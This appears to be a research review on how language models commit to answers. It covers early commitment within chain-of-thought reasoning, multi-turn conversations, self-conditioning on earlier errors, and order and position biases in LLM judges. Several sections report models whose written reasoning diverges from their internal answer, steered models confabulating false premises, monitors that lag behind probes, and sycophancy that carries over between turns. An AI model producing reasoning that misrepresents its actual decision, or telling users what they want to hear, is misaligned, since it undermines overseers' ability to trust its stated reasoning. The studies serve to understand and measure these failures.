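A model can settle on an answer early and still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the model's answer never changed in 49% of cases, but it got only 5% of all questions right, so at least 89% of the unchanged answers were wrong.

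*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared forced answers with a probe of the model's internal state and with a monitor, a second language model that read the reasoning and reported any answer the reasoning had reached. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, forced answers and the probe could usually predict the final answer from the start, long before the monitor could. In one case, the probe's confidence was over 90% from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

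On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance. For DeepSeek-R1, they then improved at almost the same rate, which suggests the model was working out the answer as it wrote. GPT-OSS showed a larger gap between its internal state and its text, but a smaller one than on MMLU.

Boppana and colleagues also found that second thoughts in the text at least partly reflect real uncertainty in the model. In responses where the probe was confident throughout, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or reported a sudden insight about half as often per step as in other responses.

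Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of a model's final answer after each reasoning step. It often jumped to a stable, high value in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning begins

A forced answer shows what the model outputs when interrupted. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer in the model's internal state at the last token before the reasoning. They tested five small instruction-tuned models on four yes/no tasks: spotting anachronisms, checking logical deductions, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

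For each model and task, they averaged the internal states that preceded a final answer of yes, did the same for no, and subtracted the no average from the yes average. The difference is a direction that serves as a probe, and the further a new state points along it, the more strongly the probe predicts yes. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random yes case above a random no case (0.5 is guessing). It scored above 0.9 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task outside logical deduction, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, as one would expect if the models were working out those answers while they wrote.

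A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used this information, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the internal state at every token the model wrote, pushing it towards the wrong answer. This method, called steering, reversed answers more often than pushes of the same size in random directions.

The steered models sometimes gave flawed reasoning for their new answers. One model justified answering yes to a question about the footballer Lionel Messi by stating that he is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, because the model invents a false premise that leads to the steered answer. Another model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged it implausible that limes were the cheapest. They call this non-entailment, because the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow.

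An LLM judge sorted the steered responses into these categories. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 47 as confabulation only, 40 as non-entailment only, 108 as both and, apparently by mistake, 5 as neither. More than half of the sample therefore had false premises and a conclusion that did not follow even from those premises. Such responses became more common as the steering grew stronger, so some of the reversals may reflect general damage to the model's reasoning.

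Confabulation is still good evidence that the direction carries meaning, because a generally confused model would be unlikely to produce exactly the false premise that its answer required. But the experiment does not show that an early commitment causes the final answer. Cox and colleagues kept pushing along that direction until the model had written its answer, so the push may have acted on the answer word directly.

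They had much less success with a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering reversed only slightly more answers than random pushes did. They suspect that reasoning models rely more on the text they generate.

That may depend on the decision, because Esakkiraja and colleagues did steer reasoning models' decisions about whether to call a tool. Changing the models' internal state made them deliberate longer and reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning often justified the reversed decision. Together with Datta's result on tool choice, this is the strongest evidence that reasoning models can decide before they reason.

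A model's internal answer and its written reasoning can also disagree without any steering. In an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the probability of the correct option on a physics question, measured from Llama 3.1 8B's internal state, stayed at or above 0.89 throughout 15 steps. But the model's written calculation arrived at 0.5 m/s instead of the correct 1.58 m/s.

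### When a test finds the answer line

Another way to test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer is to corrupt the reasoning. If replacing a step with a false one makes the final answer wrong, the step presumably contributed to the answer. Lanham and colleagues used a version of this test, and their results largely agreed with those from interrupting the reasoning.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that such tests are confounded because a model can copy the answer stated in a solution. Written solutions to GSM8K problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia gave solutions to Qwen 2.5-3B and corrupted the last third, the model's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%. Corrupting the first or middle third did no harm. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer rather than relying on calculations in the last third, since corrupting that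 third lowered accuracy by only 4 points when Garcia removed just the sentence that stated the answer.

To separate the two influences, Garcia combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% |

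The answer line mattered far more than the reasoning, though correct reasoning did make the model less likely to follow a wrong line. Position also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it was the last step of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it appeared in a header before the question. Larger models in the same family followed the wrong last line less often, 6% of the time at 14 billion parameters and 1% at 32 billion.

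Garcia proposes a three-part protocol for corruption tests:

1. Ask the question without any reasoning. If accuracy is about as high as with the reasoning, the model does not need it, and its resistance to corrupted steps says nothing about how it uses them.
2. Record where the reasoning states the final answer. If this is always the same place, repeat the test with the statement removed.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

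The third step matters because the pattern can reverse. On a set of synthetic problems whose solutions do not restate the answer at the end, corrupting the first third of the solution lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, another small model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third had no clear effect.

Garcia presents part of this work as a reanalysis of Lanham and colleagues' protocol, but it does not overturn their findings. None of their eight tasks was GSM8K, and after inserting a mistake they had the model rewrite the rest of the reasoning, whereas Garcia corrupted steps in finished solutions. But Lanham and colleagues' interruption test could have a related problem. Their sample reasoning ends by naming the correct option, so if the model's answer changes at the last sentence, the model may only be copying that option.

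### Why the estimates of early commitment differ

Garcia also tested whether models commit early while writing their own solutions. Qwen 2.5-3B attempted 200 GSM8K problems, and Garcia interrupted it after each step. Its accuracy was 1.5% before any reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% at the end. Of the problems it eventually solved, it already had the right answer after the first step in 3.5%, compared with 4.1% for Qwen 2.5-7B, or about four problems for each model. Datta's model, by contrast, kept the same answer throughout in 68% of queries.

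Much of this difference comes from the tasks, because a word problem usually takes more steps than choosing a tool or an option. On Datta's numeric problems alone, the answer stayed the same in only 23.5% of cases. The AQuA result fits this explanation, since reasoning changed the most answers on algebra in 2023.

That still leaves a gap between 23.5% and about 4%. Qwen3-4B is a newer reasoning model that wrote around 2,000 tokens on a numeric problem, while Garcia's models wrote short solutions. The newer model may be able to get more answers in one pass.

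The two measures also count different things. Datta and colleagues count any answer that never changes, including wrong ones, while Garcia counts only correct answers and looks only at the first step. Datta and colleagues also used only numeric problems with single-token answers, which makes a lucky guess more likely. If a model settled on its answer halfway through its reasoning, it would not count as committing early in Garcia's test, but in Datta's, half of its reasoning would come after the last switch. Because the studies have no models or problems in common, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining gap each difference explains.

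So reasoning first does remove most early commitment in arithmetic, at least in small models. In tool choice it mostly hides it.

### What an unchanged answer does not prove

A forced answer that matches the final one does not necessarily mean that the model had already decided and that the rest of its reasoning was unnecessary. *Drop the Act* (2026) assumes that it does. The paper defines the commitment point as the first step at which the forced answer is correct, and counts every later step as performative. Under that rule, a lucky guess on a four-option question would make all the remaining reasoning performative, even if the model then changed its answer and only later returned to the correct one.

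Forcing an answer can also make a model look more or less decided than it is, because the tester makes it choose when it was not about to answer. It may look more decided if it picks an option that is only slightly ahead. It may look less decided because the prompt puts it in a situation it would not have reached by itself, which Boppana and colleagues suggest is one reason forced answers lagged behind the probe in smaller models.

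Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, say that forced answers measure "which answer is available, not when the model decided". They interrupted models' reasoning and forced them to answer on GPQA Diamond and on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The available answer improved steadily with more reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B was right 50.4% of the time without reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. Replacing the reasoning with reasoning of the same length from another question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, so its content mattered as well as its length.

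Carlon and colleagues also tested whether models that reason more briefly reach their answers earlier. Telling Qwen3-14B that it had a limited number of tokens shortened its reasoning by 12% to 17%. But on GPQA Diamond, its accuracy at the same stopping point changed by only −0.5 to +1.3 points, so the model mostly stopped sooner without reaching its answer any faster.

They found a larger difference between the effort settings of the two gpt-oss models. Answers from finished low- or medium-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers forced from high-effort runs at the same length. Yet the high-effort runs could end up more accurate if they were allowed to finish. When the researchers interrupted all the runs at 512 tokens, most of lower effort's advantage came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. When both runs in a pair were still reasoning, there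 was no reliable difference. An answer forced from an unfinished run can therefore be a poor predictor of the model's final answer.

Later reasoning can also be useful by changing the model's confidence without changing its answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares forced and reasoned answers from a model that predicts future events. The two matched on 67% of questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. It mainly concentrated probability on the leading candidate. For a forecast, the difference between 60% and 90% confidence matters even if the predicted outcome is the same.

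Finally, the later reasoning may be a check. In the invented trajectory, the answer stays at B through the sixth and seventh sentences, but if the model had found a divisor of 397 in either one, it would have had to reconsider the other options. An answer trajectory can show that a check didn't change the answer, but not what would have happened if the check had failed.

Cox and colleagues found that, on the anachronism task, replacing a model's reasoning with an ellipsis changed its answer in only 2% to 14% of cases, depending on the model, so the models hardly needed the reasoning. But when they substituted similar reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of the answers changed. A model can therefore have an answer before it starts to reason and still change it if the reasoning contradicts it.

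## How do a model's earlier outputs affect its work over many turns?

Models usually score lower when a task takes several turns than when it fits into one message. Several differences could contribute to this. The model's earlier replies stay in the context, the context is longer, the model may have to answer before it has all the information, and the user may have argued for a wrong answer. The final score combines the effects of all these differences, so to measure one of them, an experiment has to change it and hold the others fixed.

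| Possible cause of a lower score | A comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Longer context | Short and long histories, both free of errors |
| Missing information | The same history, with and without a restatement of the whole task |
| The model's own errors | Histories of equal length with different shares of wrong answers |
| Pressure from the user | Histories of equal length, with and without a user who argues for a wrong answer |

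### Splitting one task into several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces they call shards. One instruction is a math problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards supply the rate, the target and the melting. A second model plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn. The tested model is not told that more information is coming. If it answers before the melting is revealed, it will probably give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

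Rewriting an instruction as shards might lose some of its meaning. To check for this, the researchers also gave each model all the shards in a single message, as a bulleted list. Scores in this control averaged 95.1% of those for the original instructions. When the shards arrived one per turn, scores fell by an average of 39% across 15 models. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study.

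| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Models did worse in the multi-turn version even though it gave them several attempts at tasks with right and wrong answers, with the simulated conversation ending as soon as the model answered correctly.

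More turns do not always lower the score. Laban and colleagues also split up a translation task, giving two new sentences per turn, and the scores of the two models they tested did not drop. A new sentence leaves the earlier translations valid, whereas a later detail such as the fact that snowballs melt changes the whole answer. On the main tasks, the same two models did worse even when an instruction was split into just two pieces. The lower scores seem to come from having to revise an answer, though the score used for translation is too coarse to detect small losses.

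### Lower ability or lower reliability?

Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format, so Laban and colleagues could check whether models had become worse at the tasks or just less consistent. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions across turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, and they conclude that models mostly become less reliable.

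That conclusion depends partly on how the measures work. Four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 0 and 100. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten single-message runs but only three of ten multi-turn runs. Its 90th percentile score is 100 in both settings, so its measured aptitude is unchanged and the whole loss counts as unreliability. Most people would say the model had become worse at the problem.

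The variation between runs is a practical problem. When GPT-4o received a single message, setting its temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In multi-turn conversations, unreliability stayed at about 30 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

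### Answering too soon

In the code and math tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher in the conversations with late first attempts than in those with early ones.

Early commitment could explain this. A model that answers early has to fill the gaps with assumptions, and those assumptions stay in the context alongside the facts the user supplies later. The answers also tended to grow longer with each attempt. Even programs that passed all the tests were 27% longer in multi-turn conversations than in single-message ones, perhaps because they still contained code written for requirements the model had guessed.

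But the models chose when to answer, so this is a correlation. Some instructions may both lead a model to answer early and be harder to get right. Testing whether early answers hurt performance requires changing those answers.

### Is the information missing, or is the history in the way?

Laban and colleagues came close to such a test in an extra condition, where they ran the multi-turn conversation as usual and then added a final message repeating every piece of the instructions. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 with one piece per turn, 76.6 with the added message, and 90.9 when it received all the pieces in a fresh context.

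In the second and third conditions, the model receives the complete task in a single message. The 14-point difference between them must therefore come from the length or content of the earlier conversation, not from missing information. Repeating the shards recovered 17.5 points, though some of that may come from the extra attempt. GPT-4o mini showed a similar pattern, with scores of 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4.

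*Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced the basic loss in newer models, reporting drops of at least 31% in those it tested. Training the models on their own outputs closed 75% to 100% of the gap, so writing from left to right does not make the loss unavoidable.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a 100-point scale, scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss, so a model's rank on an ordinary benchmark does not show how much its score will drop in conversation.

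They then tested how the models' own earlier replies affected their scores. They replayed each finished conversation with the same user messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points, which recovered only about a seventh of the 18.6 points the five models had lost on average.

The gain did not come from shortening the history. On a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 6.8 points with these long replacements and 6.9 with the short ones.

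The small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 22.3 points on function calls and lowered them by 13.3 on code, where an early draft is often worth keeping. Removing them also lowered DeepSeek's scores by 14.9 points overall, although the other four models gained. On tasks with right and wrong answers, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of those 195 may have failed because the user's messages no longer made sense. If the user had answered a question from the model, the replay kept the answer but deleted the question.

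To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which splitting the instruction had hurt the score and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, replacing at least one reply improved the result. This probably overstates how often a single reply caused the poor score, because the researchers had selected conversations with poor outcomes and tried about six replacements in each, so chance alone would produce some improvements. When they retested 60 of the largest effects twice, 43 were in the same direction every time.

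### Errors that lead to more errors

Small error rates add up over many turns, as they do over the steps of written reasoning, even if a model's accuracy never falls. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to one half is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99, H is about 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 it is about 693. A falling success rate on longer tasks is therefore not evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. Testing whether they do requires looking at the accuracy of each step.

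Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a simple task for *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the user names a word, and the model must add that word's number to a running total and reply with the new total. The model does not need to plan or recall anything from training. The researchers check whether each new total follows correctly from the model's previous one, so a single mistake does not make all the later answers count as wrong.

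Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy fell as the conversation went on. Even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's accuracy falls over many turns both because the context gets longer and because the earlier answers in it contain errors. They call the second effect self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with inserted ones, a set share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when all the inserted answers were correct, a drop caused by the long context. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and that drop must come from the errors.

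The largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so scale had largely solved the problem of length. But they still became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far. A history full of wrong totals looks like the work of someone who is bad at addition, and a model that predicts text better may be more likely to continue it with more wrong totals.

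With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Asking non-thinking models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations for the thinking models' result. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the problem instead of continuing the pattern, or removing their earlier thinking from the context may have protected them. The second explanation would not cover models that keep earlier thinking in the context by default.

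This seems to conflict with Laban and colleagues, who found that the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the other models when instructions arrived in pieces. A difference between the tasks could explain this. In the addition task, the model has everything it needs at every turn, so it can work out the right total whatever it said before. When an instruction is split, the early answers are wrong because the user has not yet mentioned something, and more reasoning can't supply it. The two reasoning models' replies were also 33% longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

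The effect of self-conditioning is harder to measure outside controlled experiments. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three benchmarks for agents and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, because the agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because the problem is too hard for it. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need a second run in which someone corrects the first mistake.

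### Several problems in one prompt

A tester can save time and money by putting several problems in one message, as Kim and Cho did with their 36 survey questions. The model has all the information from the start, and no user interrupts it. But its earlier answers are still in its context when it writes each new one.

Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model had to do per turn. No arrangement was best for every model. Qwen3-32B did worse when the work was spread over many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did well with very few or very many additions per turn and badly in between. The ranking of two models could therefore reverse if a tester switched from single questions to batches.

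Batches are also harder for a model that cannot write out its work. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably handle more than six additions in one message when they had to reply with only the final total. With thinking, GPT-5 handled 2,176 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432.

These additions all feed into one total, whereas in most test batches a wrong answer to one question doesn't change the correct answer to the next. If accuracy still falls towards the end of such a batch, the cause could be the longer context, carryover from earlier answers, or harder questions at the end. Shuffling the questions removes only the last of these. The answers in one batch may also share errors, so 50 answers from a single prompt can contain less information than 50 answers from fresh contexts.

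### Sticking to an answer and giving it up

The experiments so far change what a model has said about a task over several turns, whereas Kumaran and colleagues (2025) studied a single decision. A model answered a question with two options, received advice from another model, and then answered again with its first answer either visible or hidden. The question and the advice were the same in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of commitment.

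The models changed their minds less often when they could see their first answer. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted that answer, compared with advice that agreed with it.

If a model is 70% confident in its answer and its adviser is right 70% of the time, then by Bayes' rule, agreement should raise the model's confidence to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, and disagreement should lower it to 50%. This response is balanced because the two shifts are the same size on the log-odds scale, 0.85 up or down. If the model over-reacts to criticism, its confidence falls well below 50% and it switches answers, even though the evidence for the two options is equal.

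A model's tendency to stick to its earlier answers and its oversensitivity to criticism have opposite effects, so each can mask the other. A model with both might change its answer at a reasonable rate after a challenge, so a test that only counts those changes could make it look well calibrated. Having both tendencies also helps to explain why models can keep their own early assumptions in one test and abandon correct answers in another.

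### Which kinds of behavior carry over?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how three behaviors carry over from one reply to the next: factual errors, refusals to answer harmful requests, and sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they seem to want to hear. They ran conversations on three open models, kept each question similar in topic to the one before, and recorded whether each reply showed the behavior. If the conversation history has no influence, a model should be equally likely to refuse whether or not it has just refused.

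The second and third columns of the table give averages for the three models. The last column comes from a stricter test on one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, in which the researchers compared replies to the same question after different histories. The column shows how much difference the previous reply made.

| Behavior and question set | Likelihood if it appeared in the previous reply | Likelihood if it did not | Difference with the question held fixed |
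|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 17 points |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 5 points |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a right answer | 55% | 23% | 20 points |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 25% | 11% | 13 points |
| Factual error, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 3 points |
| Factual error, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 3 points |

Simhi and colleagues conclude that refusal carries over most strongly and factual error least, but the claim about refusal is doubtful. Neighboring questions were similar, and a model that refuses to explain how to make one weapon will probably refuse to explain how to make another, with or without a conversation history. In a stricter test that keeps the question the same, the effect on refusal shrinks from nearly 60 points to 17 or 5, and sycophancy carries over about as much or more. That test covers only one small model and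 only questions on which the model's behavior varied, so it does not settle the order either. Factual errors carry over least in both comparisons.

Carryover almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing. This could mean that history matters only within a topic. It could also mean that much of the original effect came from neighboring questions being similar.

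They also found that the models' average internal states for refusing and answering were 34 to 67 degrees apart, depending on the model and question set, compared with 6 to 14 degrees for wrong and right factual answers. Carryover was generally stronger for behaviors with wider angles. But when the topics were shuffled, the carryover faded while the angles stayed about the same, so a wide angle is not enough to keep a model in one state.

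### Telling a model to ignore what came before

User pressure is the remaining cause. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user argue more and more insistently over several turns for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdraw. The study covers seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters and two sets of 500 questions, giving 14 combinations of model and question set. The main measure is the probability of the wrong answer after the withdrawal minus its probability in a clean conversation.

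On MMLU-Pro questions, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.09 in a clean conversation and 0.92 under pressure. After the user told it to ignore the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge, the probability was still 0.75. Qwen2.5-14B recovered much better on questions about common misconceptions, where the probability rose from 0.08 to 0.93 and then fell to 0.11.

Shnaidman compared several ways of undoing the pressure. A combination counts as recovered only if its accuracy, its probabilities and its overall confidence all return close to their clean values.

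| What happens before the final question | Combinations recovered, of 14 |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | 2 |
| System message warns about the pressure | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the history | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the facts replaces the history | 12 |
| Someone deletes the history | 14 |

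The last result is close to guaranteed, since deleting the history recreates the clean conversation. The low counts at the top also slightly understate recovery, because a combination can fail the test after recovering most of the way. Still, the contrast is large. In five combinations with strong effects, the remaining bias was 0.46 with the full history and 0.28 with the two most insistent stages removed. It reached zero only when no pressure was left in the context.

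Conversation length cannot explain the bias, because neutral conversations of similar length left none. Mentioning the false answer had a smaller effect than having a user argue for it. But the history also contains the model's own replies, in which it often agreed with the user. Shnaidman points out that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the user's pressure from that of the model's consistency with itself. One way to separate them would be to keep the user's messages and replace the model's replies, as Li and colleagues did.

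Good evidence can override the history even when the history remains in the conversation. When Shnaidman left the pressure in place but added a block of trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. The evidence came from the benchmark's own answers, so this shows only that the models could use the right answer once they had it. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar recovery in six-turn conversations about images. Accuracy collapsed after the user introduced a false premise in the third turn, then recovered in the sixth, when the user told the model to look closely again at the image, which had been available throughout. These conversations also mix the user's false claims with earlier errors, so they do not separate the two causes either.

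### What is lost when the history goes

Deleting the history works well, but many questions depend on what came before, so a tester can't simply ask every question in a fresh context. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, took 180 real conversations and had GPT-5.4-mini answer the final user message with and without the earlier turns. A second model judged whether the two answers differed enough to change what the user would do, for example by recommending a different product. Weighted to match the larger pool of conversations, the results showed such a difference in 44.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 34% to 56%).

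Removing the history removes the user's goals, budget and corrections along with the model's replies. Much of the effect is therefore probably due to missing information, and it should not be read as a measure of commitment. The quality scores support this explanation, since answers based on the full conversation satisfied the request better in 36.2% of cases and worse in 6.0%.

A summary of at most 160 words brought the quality almost back to that of the full conversation, but 30.8% of the answers still differed materially. Some of that difference may be chance, because the model wrote only one answer per condition and might recommend different things if it answered the same full conversation twice. Without knowing how often that happens, we can't tell how much of either percentage is due to the history.

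*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the user's words from that of the model's. Using real conversations and four models, including GPT-5.2, the researchers removed different parts of the history and had an LLM judge compare the answers. Deleting the whole history made the answers much worse. Deleting only the assistant's replies made them slightly worse, and replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often improved them.

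An example from Huang and colleagues shows how keeping a full earlier reply in the history can do harm. A user had asked for code that used one method of simplifying data and later wanted a different method. The model copied a setting from the old code that did not belong in the new version, but it wrote correct code when the old code was left out. Most of the replies in these histories came from the original chat logs, so the main comparison concerns old replies in general and not a model's own. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies, leaving those replies out often made no difference to quality.

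## How does order affect models that grade other outputs?

Several of the experiments described so far used an LLM judge to decide which answers were better. If the order of the material or an earlier score shifts the judge's scores, the results for the models it grades will contain that error.

### Score first or reasons first?

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, tested whether a judge's scores depend on whether it gives them before or after its reasons, using OpenAI models of the time. They grouped machine-written dialogues into 25 sets with problems such as repetition and contradiction, and had each model rate every set ten times on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The table gives the average ratings from two versions of GPT-4 replying in JSON.

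| Judge | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

The older version rated the same dialogues two points worse when it wrote its reasons first, although the reasons were similar in both orders. The later version's ratings did not worsen in this way. They changed more when the prompt asked for reasons, even if the reasons came after the score. Sin and colleagues found the same kind of effect in models answering questions.

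Chen and colleagues suggest that writing the reasons first may help a judge follow its instructions more fully. But they collected no human ratings, so the experiment cannot show which order is more accurate, or whether the dialogues were bad enough to deserve a 5.34 rather than a 3.26.

Studies that compare model judges with people disagree about the best order. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, had the open model OLMo2-32B rate short texts from 0 to 2 on qualities such as fluency. Its ratings agreed better with those of human raters when it gave the score before the explanation. This order also reduced the tokens per judgment from about 150 to 10. The human raters were the researchers themselves, and the size of the advantage is unknown because the paper gives no agreement figures for the other order.

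*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of news summaries with experts' ratings. A single score without prior reasoning, at temperature zero, matched the experts better than an average of ten scores with reasoning. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Chiang and Lee that found no significant difference between rating first and analyzing first.

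Reasoning helped more in mathematics. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 judge answers to ten math questions, each in two orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, in 6 when it had to work through the problem first, and in 3 when it had a reference solution. The default prompt already asked for an explanation before the verdict, so the improvement came from the kind of reasoning rather than from placing it first.

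A fourth comparison uses messages that people had sorted into three compliance classes. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two halves of this set. Across both halves, GPT-4.1 classified 215 of 441 messages correctly with the ordinary prompt and 231 when it had to analyze each criterion first. When the prompt instead warned it to ignore earlier scores, although there were none, it classified 229 correctly. Requiring analysis therefore helped only slightly more than adding an irrelevant instruction.

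These results fit the pattern in the models being tested. Reasoning before grading helps when the grade depends on a calculation, but may add little when it depends on an impression, such as whether a sentence is fluent.

### Which response comes first?

Many judges compare two responses instead of scoring one. Position bias is the tendency to favor a response because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues measured it when they introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, then showed each pair of answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46%, and Claude-v1 on 24%.

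Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75% of cases, but in only 11% after the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt. Much of its apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the name "Assistant A". The test was also deliberately hard because it compared two answers from the same model, which are often about equally good. Position bias is strongest when responses are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

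In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench responses in March and April 2026, showing each pair in both orders. They measured the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that went to the first position, so 0 means no overall preference and 0.5 means the judge always picks the same position.

| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
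| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

Several judges have almost no overall bias, but using a newer or larger model doesn't guarantee this. GPT-5.4 was more biased than its smaller version. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three thinking models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would all have bias scores below 0.05, but only Gemini did. The two most biased judges also gave very consistent results, with test-retest reliability above 0.95, so running them again would not have revealed their bias.

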